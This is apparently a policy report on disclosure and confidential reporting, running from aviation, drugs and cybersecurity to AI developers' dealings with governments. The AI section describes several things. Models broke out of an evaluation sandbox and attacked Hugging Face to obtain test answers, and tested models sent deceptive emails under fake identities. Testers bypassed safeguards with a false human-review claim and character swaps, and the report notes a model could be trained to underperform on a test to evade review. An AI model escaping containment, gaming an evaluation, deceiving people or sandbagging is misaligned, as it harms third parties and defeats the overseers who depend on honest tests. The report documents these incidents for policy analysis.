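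Publishing the 2022 warnings might have changed the behaviour of supervisors as well as investors. Regulators acted sooner once the public could read their orders, and supervisors who expected their warnings to be read might also have followed them up faster. They might also have written vaguer warnings. Orders after 1989 were longer and more standardised, which suggests that faster action and vaguer wording could occur together.

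### Letters that turn down a drug

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter". The letter explains why and may advise on new trials that would settle the agency's doubts. *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (Clinical Informatics News, 2015) reports that American companies long maintained that these letters were part of a confidential application process, while the European Medicines Agency had to publish the same kind of information. American investors and patients usually had only the company's press release.

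In 2015 Peter Lurie, an FDA official, and his colleagues used their access to the letters to compare 61 of them, from August 2008 to June 2013, with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015). For another 13, the company issued a release that matched none of the statements in the letter, according to FDAnews' *FDA Presses Drugmakers to Publish Complete Response Letters*. So in 24 of the 61 cases, or about two in five, someone who relied on the company's announcements learned none of the agency's reasons.

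Overall, the press releases matched only 14% of the reasons the agency had given, according to The Pharma Letter's *BMJ study shows pharma companies routinely fail to publicly acknowledge reason* (2015). Some of this gap is harmless, because a press release is short and a rejection letter may list many minor faults, but lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting serious safety findings. The agency raised concerns about safety or effectiveness in 87% of the letters, and companies left out 85% of those concerns, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Publishes 200 Complete Response Letters* (2025). Lurie told The Rheumatologist that companies didn't mention most findings linking a drug to a higher death rate.

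Companies revealed even less about an earlier kind of rejection, in which the FDA refuses to begin reviewing an application it considers inadequate. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 such refusals. Companies had disclosed 16 of them and 5% of the agency's 644 reasons, but they issued a press release for 50 of the 61 complete response letters. A likely explanation is that investors notice a company's silence when they are waiting for a decision on a drug, but not when they don't know the company has applied.

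Both studies compare letters with public statements, so they don't show what companies told investors in private. An executive who told a fund manager the real reasons for a rejection would often have broken Regulation Fair Disclosure, because those reasons are likely to be material. The companies' public silence is well documented, but nobody has measured how many were also silent in private meetings.

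### The FDA publishes its side

According to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*, Lurie saw three remedies. Companies could publish the letters or write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, which he thought would probably require a change in its regulations. Ten years later, the agency published the letters itself.

The FDA began cautiously on 10 July 2025, posting more than 200 letters in a single database, all about applications from 2020 to 2024 that it had later approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most were already on the agency's website, among the papers for each approved drug. The database made them easier to find but revealed little about drugs that had failed.

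The second release, on 4 September, contained 89 unpublished letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, note that the public had never had access to such letters before. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leaves in the company's name. One reason it gave was that publication would make companies give investors complete information.

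If a company omits a death rate from its press release, readers may now find it in the letter soon afterwards. That should lead companies to write more accurate press releases, or at least to say less in them. It is still unclear how much companies have changed what they say or how often they meet the agency. Researchers could repeat Lurie's comparison with letters sent after September 2025, using the original results as a baseline. They could use the same companies' statements about European rejections as a comparison group, because the rules there did not change at the same time.

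Meetings would be harder to study. A company whose rejection is public has a new reason to meet the agency quickly, so that it can tell investors it has a plan. In that case, publication and private meetings would be complements. Reviewers might also prefer to give their bluntest advice in person. The FDA's announcement covers complete response letters and does not mention meetings or refusals to begin a review. A company that learns in a meeting that its application will fail could withdraw it before the agency writes a letter, leaving no letter to publish.

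Firms' loss of candour is probably a smaller problem for medicines than for banks. A drug company must hand over its trial results to win approval, whatever the agency later publishes, while a bank can often keep operating without volunteering its doubts about its own loans. For medicines, the greater risk is that rejection letters will fill up with standard phrases, as the bank orders did. Companies would then lose some of the specific advice they need to fix an application and would have to ask for it in conversation.

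The bank regulators' experience also affects how to interpret any future figures on AI. If a state had to publish its replies to AI developers' confidential incident reports, its officials would have reasons to reply more often, to rely on facts that outsiders could check, and to discuss delicate points by telephone instead. A rise in published replies might then reflect a change in the officials' behavior, even if the developers were behaving as before.

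## Required incident reports beside confidential voluntary ones: aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity

Regulators write bank orders and drug rejection letters themselves, but they usually learn of an accident or near miss only if somebody involved reports it. The law often requires reports of the most serious events. For the rest, safety agencies rely on people to report their mistakes voluntarily and in confidence, and people might stop if they feared that every admission could be used against them. Aviation has had both kinds of report for half a century, so it provides the longest record of the two operating together.

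### Near misses in the air

According to the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, of any accident and of certain incidents, such as a flight control failure. A crew that misunderstands an instruction but lands safely may not have to report anything.

In December 1974 a misunderstanding of this kind killed all 92 people on a TWA flight that hit a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

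The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes pilots who break its rules, had already tried to collect reports of near misses itself. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) said many people were probably not reporting them for fear of punishment. For one year the agency promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, and to withhold names from the public on request. It extended the promise through 1971 and then withdrew it, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

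That withdrawal should be a good test of whether immunity matters, but the FAA's notice gives no counts of reports before and after it. The agency's later counts were unreliable. After the FAA dismissed most of the country's striking air traffic controllers in 1981, it cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group used a freedom-of-information request to get the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that the agency had never entered in its database. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, writes that the FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

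### Why pilots trusted NASA

In 1975, after the TWA crash, the FAA started a broader voluntary programme, which failed. Eisenbraun (1980) explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that most aviation organisations opposed it. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from its earlier study of near collisions, and they did not want their members confessing to the agency that could punish them.

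The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Its designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year but were soon getting more than 5,000.

The change of recipient is the obvious explanation, but other things changed too. The FAA also agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes out of the database, and the organisations that had opposed the first programme now urged their members to take part. Nobody knows how many reports NASA would have received without those organisations' support.

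Eisenbraun describes how the early system worked. NASA first picked out reports of crimes and accidents and passed them to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the reporter's name attached. An analyst read the rest and could telephone the reporter for more detail. About 16% of reports needed a call, and NASA reached roughly 70% of those reporters. NASA then removed anything that could identify the reporter, aiming to do so within 72 hours, and returned a strip of the form as proof that the person had reported. It later destroyed the original. Around 1979 the FAA said there had been no breach of confidentiality in more than 17,000 reports.

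NASA's system keeps the source of each report secret but lets the public search many of the anonymised reports. The American AI laws do not make the content of confidential reports public in this way.

### How much immunity is enough?

The first version of the system protected everyone involved in an incident from punishment if one person reported it within five days. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end this immunity and keep only the anonymity. He argued that NASA had shown it could keep reporters' identities secret, so the FAA could safely punish violations it learned about in other ways.

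According to Bond, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but could not take another 116 because of the immunity. He complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to report anything that might be close to a violation. His regional directors said the system had taught them nothing useful they did not already know.

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the damage. He found that about 28% of the halted cases failed because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had filed a report. He blamed the FAA's own equipment or procedures for another 40%. Only about 3% of the reports concerned enforcement, but Eisenbraun points out that people who file reports often don't know whether they have broken a rule. Removing the immunity could therefore have discouraged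 many people who had done nothing punishable from reporting.

Bond backed down and accepted a compromise. Under the present terms, set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a reporter broke the rules, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. A colleague's report no longer protects them.

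Reports kept increasing under the narrower protection. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* puts the number at 32,000 a year in the late 1990s, and NASA's own figures carry the count forward:

| Period | Reports to NASA |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year |
| Late 1990s | About 32,000 a year |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

By April 2026 NASA generally received more than 10,000 reports a month. The duty to report accidents was in force throughout, so it clearly did not stop voluntary reporting. The growth is weaker evidence of greater candour, because the number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the industry. Online forms have also made reporting easier, and airlines now forward reports from their own programmes. The narrower waiver may have raised the total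 too, since two pilots who make a mistake together each need to file a report to be sure the waiver covers them.

### When pilots stopped reporting to their airlines

Many airlines run their own voluntary programmes, in which employees can disclose possible violations without fear of FAA penalties or company discipline. The FAA tested the idea with a few airlines and issued general guidance in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety*. A 1996 statute also lets the agency withhold volunteered safety information from freedom-of-information requests.

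These programmes have to be renewed every two years, which gives employees a chance to leave. Delta's pilots stopped taking part in 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways followed in late 2008 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). In each case the pilots were in dispute with the airline. Delta reached an agreement to restart its programme only in January 2009. The pilots could still report to NASA, but their airlines lost a source of warnings for reasons unrelated to any new duty to disclose.

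A gentler decline in reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's shared programme for small operators is harder to interpret. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests better weather and safer flying as reasons, but says that fewer people may have been taking part. NASA was averaging 11,000 reports a month at the time, so there was no general decline in reporting.

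Required and voluntary reports can also serve different purposes. By 2011, operators had to tell accident investigators about certain alerts from collision-avoidance systems, even though airlines and government were already voluntarily sharing large amounts of flight data. *Partners and Programs* (Rosenkrans, 2011) found early signs that investigators could fix a local hazard quickly, while analysis of the shared data might take years to produce improvements across the whole system.

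### Hospitals miss most of what they should report

Reporting rules for American hospitals vary by state. Some states require reports of serious harm and publish the results by hospital, some require reports but keep them confidential, and others leave reporting voluntary. *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Joel Weissman and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 203 hospital leaders in six states, two of each kind.

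Of these leaders, 69% thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents inside the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. These are predictions, and leaders with experience of public reporting seem slightly less worried. In states that already published reports, 22% were willing to have the hospital's name released, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. When given hypothetical cases, more than 90% of leaders said their hospital would tell the state about an incident that caused serious injury, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one, even when it would tell the patient's family.

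Hospitals report far fewer harmful events than states require. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared reports with the medical records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Hospitals' internal systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed these patients. About 12% of the events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only 1% of all events.

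Most of the events that hospitals failed to report to the state were also missing from their internal systems, which suggests that deliberate concealment was not the main reason. Often the staff had not thought of the events as reportable. A state that wants more reports may therefore get more of them by helping nurses recognise incidents than by changing who can read the reports.

Pennsylvania shows that mandatory reporting can cover near misses if the reports stay confidential. Its hospitals must report events whether or not they harmed anyone, and they send the state more than 200,000 reports a year. Minnesota, which publishes results by hospital, requires reports only for a short list of serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and receives a few hundred a year. Because the two states require different reports, the difference in numbers doesn't show the effect of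 publicity.

A duty to report can also weaken the protection for voluntary reports. A 2005 federal law bars lawsuits from using what hospitals share with patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse errors. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's supreme court ruled that this protection did not cover incident records that state law required the hospital to keep, even though the hospital had placed them in its voluntary system. After such a ruling, a lawyer might well advise staff to write down less, but nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

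### Three cybersecurity rules

One law requires companies to report cyberattacks publicly, and another will soon require them to report confidentially. A third protects companies that share information voluntarily.

| Rule | Who learns of the attack | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEC incident disclosure (2023) | Everyone, within four business days of the company deciding that the incident is material | In force |
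| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA (2022) | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | Not yet in force; final rule under White House review |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Whichever agencies and companies the victim chooses to tell | In force until 11 December 2026 |

The SEC's disclosure duty applies to publicly traded companies, and in September 2026 Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* listed it among the duties that would continue alongside CIRCIA. Companies must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but can leave out technical details that would hamper their response. The attorney general can delay publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company that wants a delay must talk to the government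 within days, so the duty can lead to private communication that might not otherwise have happened.

The SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule also seems to have prevented some private communication because companies misread it. In June 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC's corporation finance division, said that some companies believed the rule barred them from telling business partners anything beyond what they had published. He explained that it did not, and that Regulation Fair Disclosure also left room for such conversations. He did not say how many companies had made the mistake.

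CIRCIA will cover far more organisations, about 316,000 according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), in sectors from energy to health care. CISA sent its final rule for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. CISA will be able to subpoena companies that do not report.

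Congress tried to keep the new duty from frightening companies. The Act exempts both required and voluntary reports from freedom-of-information requests and prevents regulators from punishing a company based solely on what it reports. While it waits for the rule, the agency still encourages most companies to report voluntarily, and in November it introduced a more detailed reporting form.

### Two lapses in legal protection

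The 2015 sharing law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing, exempts that sharing from antitrust law and keeps what they tell the government confidential. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign against American telephone networks. Companies worked with the FBI on that response, but the law firm does not show that they would have shared less without the protections.

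The law expired on 1 October 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and again briefly in early 2026. If companies share only because the law protects them, sharing should have dropped during these lapses. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the 2025 lapse appears to have had a limited effect, but gives no figures.

Even a good count would have been hard to interpret. The first lapse lasted about six weeks, and Congress later restored the protections retroactively. Companies may have expected this and kept sharing information as usual. A permanent expiry could have a much larger effect, because lawyers would have to rewrite sharing agreements that rely on the protections.

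In a July 2026 letter, industry groups told House leaders that another lapse in the cyber information-sharing law would undermine Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities, according to *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (Federal News Network, 2026). *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities are asking for an extension through 2035. The groups know their members' lawyers well, but they benefit from the legal protection whether or not it increases sharing.

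Companies that commented on CIRCIA worried instead that the proposed rule would cover too many companies, collect sensitive information from victims and flood the agency with trivial reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Too many reports could indirectly harm voluntary sharing if staff who used to call companies back spent their time sorting forms. This is still a prediction because the reporting requirement has not taken effect.

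CIRCIA may eventually let researchers make the missing measurement of how mandatory reporting affects voluntary sharing. About 72,000 of the organisations it covers are defence contractors that already have to report cyber incidents to the military. Researchers could compare their voluntary sharing with that of newly covered companies, before and after the rule takes effect. CISA would have to start counting informal calls and tips now, since it can't reconstruct them later.

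### Conditions for keeping both kinds of report

In all three fields, required and voluntary reporting exist side by side, but the evidence for what makes this possible varies a good deal.

| Condition | Where it has applied | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The body that collects voluntary reports cannot punish the reporter | NASA | Fairly strong: the FAA's programme failed and NASA's succeeded within a year, though pilots' organisations also changed their advice |
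| Reporting brings some protection from punishment | NASA and airline programmes | Moderate: the FAA and pilots both thought so, but reports kept growing after the protection became narrower |
| Employees trust their own company | Airline programmes | Moderate: pilots at four airlines stopped taking part during disputes |
| Nobody can identify the reporter | NASA | Plausible but untested, because NASA has never withdrawn anonymity |
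| The duty is limited to serious events | Aviation and some states' hospitals | Weak: Pennsylvania also requires reports of near misses and receives a great many |
| The law shields companies from lawsuits and public-records requests | Cybersecurity | Weak: the lapses were short and nobody published counts |

Anonymity would be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for AI developers. A report about a near collision could come from any of thousands of crews, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and a description of the model might identify its developer. Those companies have many employees, though, so a body like NASA could protect an engineer who reports a skipped safety test, even if everyone could guess where the engineer worked.

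## AI developers and governments since 2023

The first American requirement to report on advanced AI called for confidential reports. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about the largest models they were training, describe how they protected the models' weights, and hand over the results of safety tests. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold California later adopted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

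Government testing of unreleased models, the best-documented form of contact between developers and officials, continued after the order's reporting requirement ended. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to a Commerce Department office since 2024, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. This suggests that the requirement was not what brought developers to officials. But the required reports were also private, so officials did lose one private source of information, and outsiders can't tell how much they had learned from it.

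SB 53 took effect in January 2026, nearly a year after the order ended. No American rule of this kind was in force in 2025, so that year is useful to compare with 2026. The European AI Act complicates the comparison, because its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and cover many of the same companies.

### Testing models before release

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it examine their models before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently renegotiated their own agreements.

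By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. These covered unreleased models and apparently released ones too, so the total is not a count of private tests. It also spans about two years, with no breakdown by year. If CAISI published a date for each evaluation, researchers could at least see whether testing sped up after January 2026.

The tests let officials try to break a model, which they can't do by reading a test score in a transparency report. Developers sometimes hand over versions with reduced safeguards so that CAISI can look for dangerous abilities directly. In earlier work with Anthropic, testers got past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

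The companies take part voluntarily and can withdraw at any time, and CAISI, which has fewer than 200 staff, cannot block a release. The Next Web argues that developers take part largely to avoid legislation, since several draft bills would make testing compulsory. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part also signals responsibility and increases demand for security products. If The Next Web is right, the prospect of a mandatory rule can lead to more voluntary contact.

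Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, and some of what it learns becomes public. In July 2026 it found that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models had created fake online identities and sent deceptive emails. These findings came from a private exchange and were made public although no disclosure law required it.

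### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company briefed US officials about it and at first gave access only to a group of partners. SB 53 had been in force for about three months at the time.

Contact soon went beyond briefings. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, was already using the model. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let its models power autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of people inside the United States. Because different parts of the government had such different relationships with Anthropic, a single count of the company's contacts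 with "the government" would mean very little.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The agencies would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" and would design a voluntary framework for those models' developers. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval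 (Alston & Bird, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*).

Later in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 after users reportedly bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model for review would have had this order in mind, so it is hard to say how voluntary the review is.

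### A rulebook for those in the room

The White House presented the framework on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies accepted it, and the administration said it did not plan to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan reports that a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the launch version. The model stays in a high-security environment, where the government logs access in detail and even the developer's employees face limits on using it. The framework apparently covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but someone who knew about the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined which abilities or risks would qualify.

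Only a handful of companies attended officials' discussions of the framework, Nolan's source said. Smaller developers, and those that let anyone download their models' weights, complain that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules. Downloadable models seem to fall outside the framework, which spares their developers a delay but might lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some "trusted partners", whose names are secret, will also get early access to the most powerful models.

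This complaint resembles the one that led to Regulation Fair Disclosure, except that here the government gives out the information. A company that knows the testing criteria can plan its product launches around them, and no securities rule on selective disclosure would help a small developer that doesn't know them.

Critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, describes a "de facto licensing regime". SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

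The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A published test of hacking ability would show attackers which abilities matter most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it to escape review. Officials may also rely on classified intelligence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to such intelligence and to secure computing among the things that only the federal government can bring to AI safety.

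This argument justifies only part of what the administration has withheld. Officials could publish who takes part, how long a review lasts, which agency decides and how a company can appeal, all without revealing any test questions. The threshold for a covered model would be harder to publish, because it is itself a measure of hacking ability. OpenAI supports the reviews, but its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, also asked for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that lets companies release models quickly. With a classified benchmark, officials could meet his request for timelines more easily than his request for criteria.

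The proposed FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, could move the reviews by putting oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that a civilian agency "can be seen and questioned". The bill would change who receives developers' private information and how far Congress can examine the recipients' use of it, but wouldn't necessarily make the information public.

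Later talks produced more public information, including commitments that outsiders can check, although the discussions themselves remain private. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September, after a roundtable with President Trump. It deals with independent audits and internal controls. Officials met the companies again on 3 December, and the White House announced what they had agreed. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027.

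### Private drafts of public rules

Some private contact is about the disclosure laws themselves. Anthropic published its ideas for a federal law in June 2026 and had shared a draft bill with members of Congress by early November. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the draft as early and private. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about certain imminent risks. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

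OpenAI's blueprint would likewise replace the state laws with federal law. It proposes compulsory testing by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not stop a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan objects that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the participants with the most technical expertise, and that public consultation is the usual protection against this.

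Khan also objects that the blueprint would let developers write their own public reports and decide what to redact, while the yearly audit would check whether they had followed their own frameworks, not whether the redactions were fair. Khan proposes that developers also file an unredacted version in confidence with a regulator, since on this view no one can rely on the public report without it.

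### An attack that California's law did not cover

SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills with the usual safety filters switched off when the models broke out of an isolated environment. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

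In California's view, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. An official from the office that receives incident reports told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

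Lawyers could argue over most of this. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure that the exclusion applies, because OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking skills, not an attack on another company. They think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet.

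An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. SB 53 neither prompted nor replaced this contact because, on the state's reading, the law did not apply.

Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could decide what to reveal and when. Mission Local reported that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May, and Reuters later linked its agents to a May attack on a German website that OpenAI had not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta announced similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did. Other developers may have had similar incidents and told nobody, or told only officials. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

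Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general announced an investigation into the attack and sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. Another developer could reasonably decide to have its lawyers review a disclosure before any official sees it. OpenAI had less choice than most about disclosing the attack, since Hugging Face had already made it public.

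OpenAI responded by asking California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers report more kinds of incidents, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. A wider duty to report would reduce the disadvantage of being candid, because quieter companies would have to report too.

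### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement, the companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

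The public learned of the findings in stages. The government referred to them on 2 December, when it urged faster adoption of newer standards without the weaknesses. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets, and the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements to calm people.

Secrecy is easy to defend here because anyone who learned the method before banks and governments had replaced the affected systems could use it against them. Telling the government first gave defenders a head start. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But without the dates, outsiders can't check the claim that the companies reported promptly.

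No disclosure law seems to have required these reports. A weakness that has harmed nobody is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. A developer might have to mention it in a quarterly risk summary, but that would go to California's emergency office. The companies chose to tell the NSA, which has the expertise to do far more about it.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not necessarily do everything the NSA wanted. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), but they appeared to be continuing their tests. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about the request. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same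 discoveries.

### Confidential dealings in Brussels

In Europe, much of the private exchange follows a written procedure, because signatories of the Code of Practice file confidential documents with the AI Office. The Commission's published list of meetings need not include any in which signatories answer the Office's questions about those documents. An outsider would therefore have trouble telling whether a signatory only files its reports or also speaks to the AI Office every week.

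European officials want more than written disclosures. The EU also demanded access to Mythos for its cyber defences, The Next Web reported in May 2026. A confidential report can describe what a model can do, but someone looking for security flaws in a European bank's software needs to use the model.

Information that AI developers give EU regulators could also reach the US government. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with other governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this route, and find it confusing that some American state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about developers' internal use of models. If it did, a federal agency might get an American company's risk forecast from the EU more easily than the company's risk summary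 from Illinois, and would have one less reason to contact the company directly.

### Informal sharing beside required reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants informal sharing to continue alongside mandatory reports. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a developer briefing an agency on a new capability or early results from its own attempts to break a model. Such exchanges can be informal and continuous, whereas a required report follows a specific event and usually goes in one direction. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit near misses and early warnings better than mandatory reports do.

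The Forum's main worry is that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if sharing information informally could trigger a duty to report. For example, a developer might tell a working group about a new way to get round its safeguards, and a regulator might later treat that message as proof that the developer knew of a reportable incident. The developer's lawyers would then tell it to share less in future.

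The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says that shared information led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but it does not say how many exchanges took place, and it is still exploring how to share information with governments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of how the agreement is used as unclear. The institute also found no commitment by Meta to notify governments when a model crosses a danger threshold, but it could look only for published commitments, so Meta may have had private ones.

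The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, and it offers no evidence that a reporting duty has reduced sharing among them. In aviation, voluntary reports kept increasing while accident reporting was mandatory. But pilots sent their voluntary reports to NASA, which could not punish them, whereas a regulator may later investigate an AI developer that briefs it. The Forum's warning is therefore more plausible for briefings to regulators than for exchanges between engineers at different companies.

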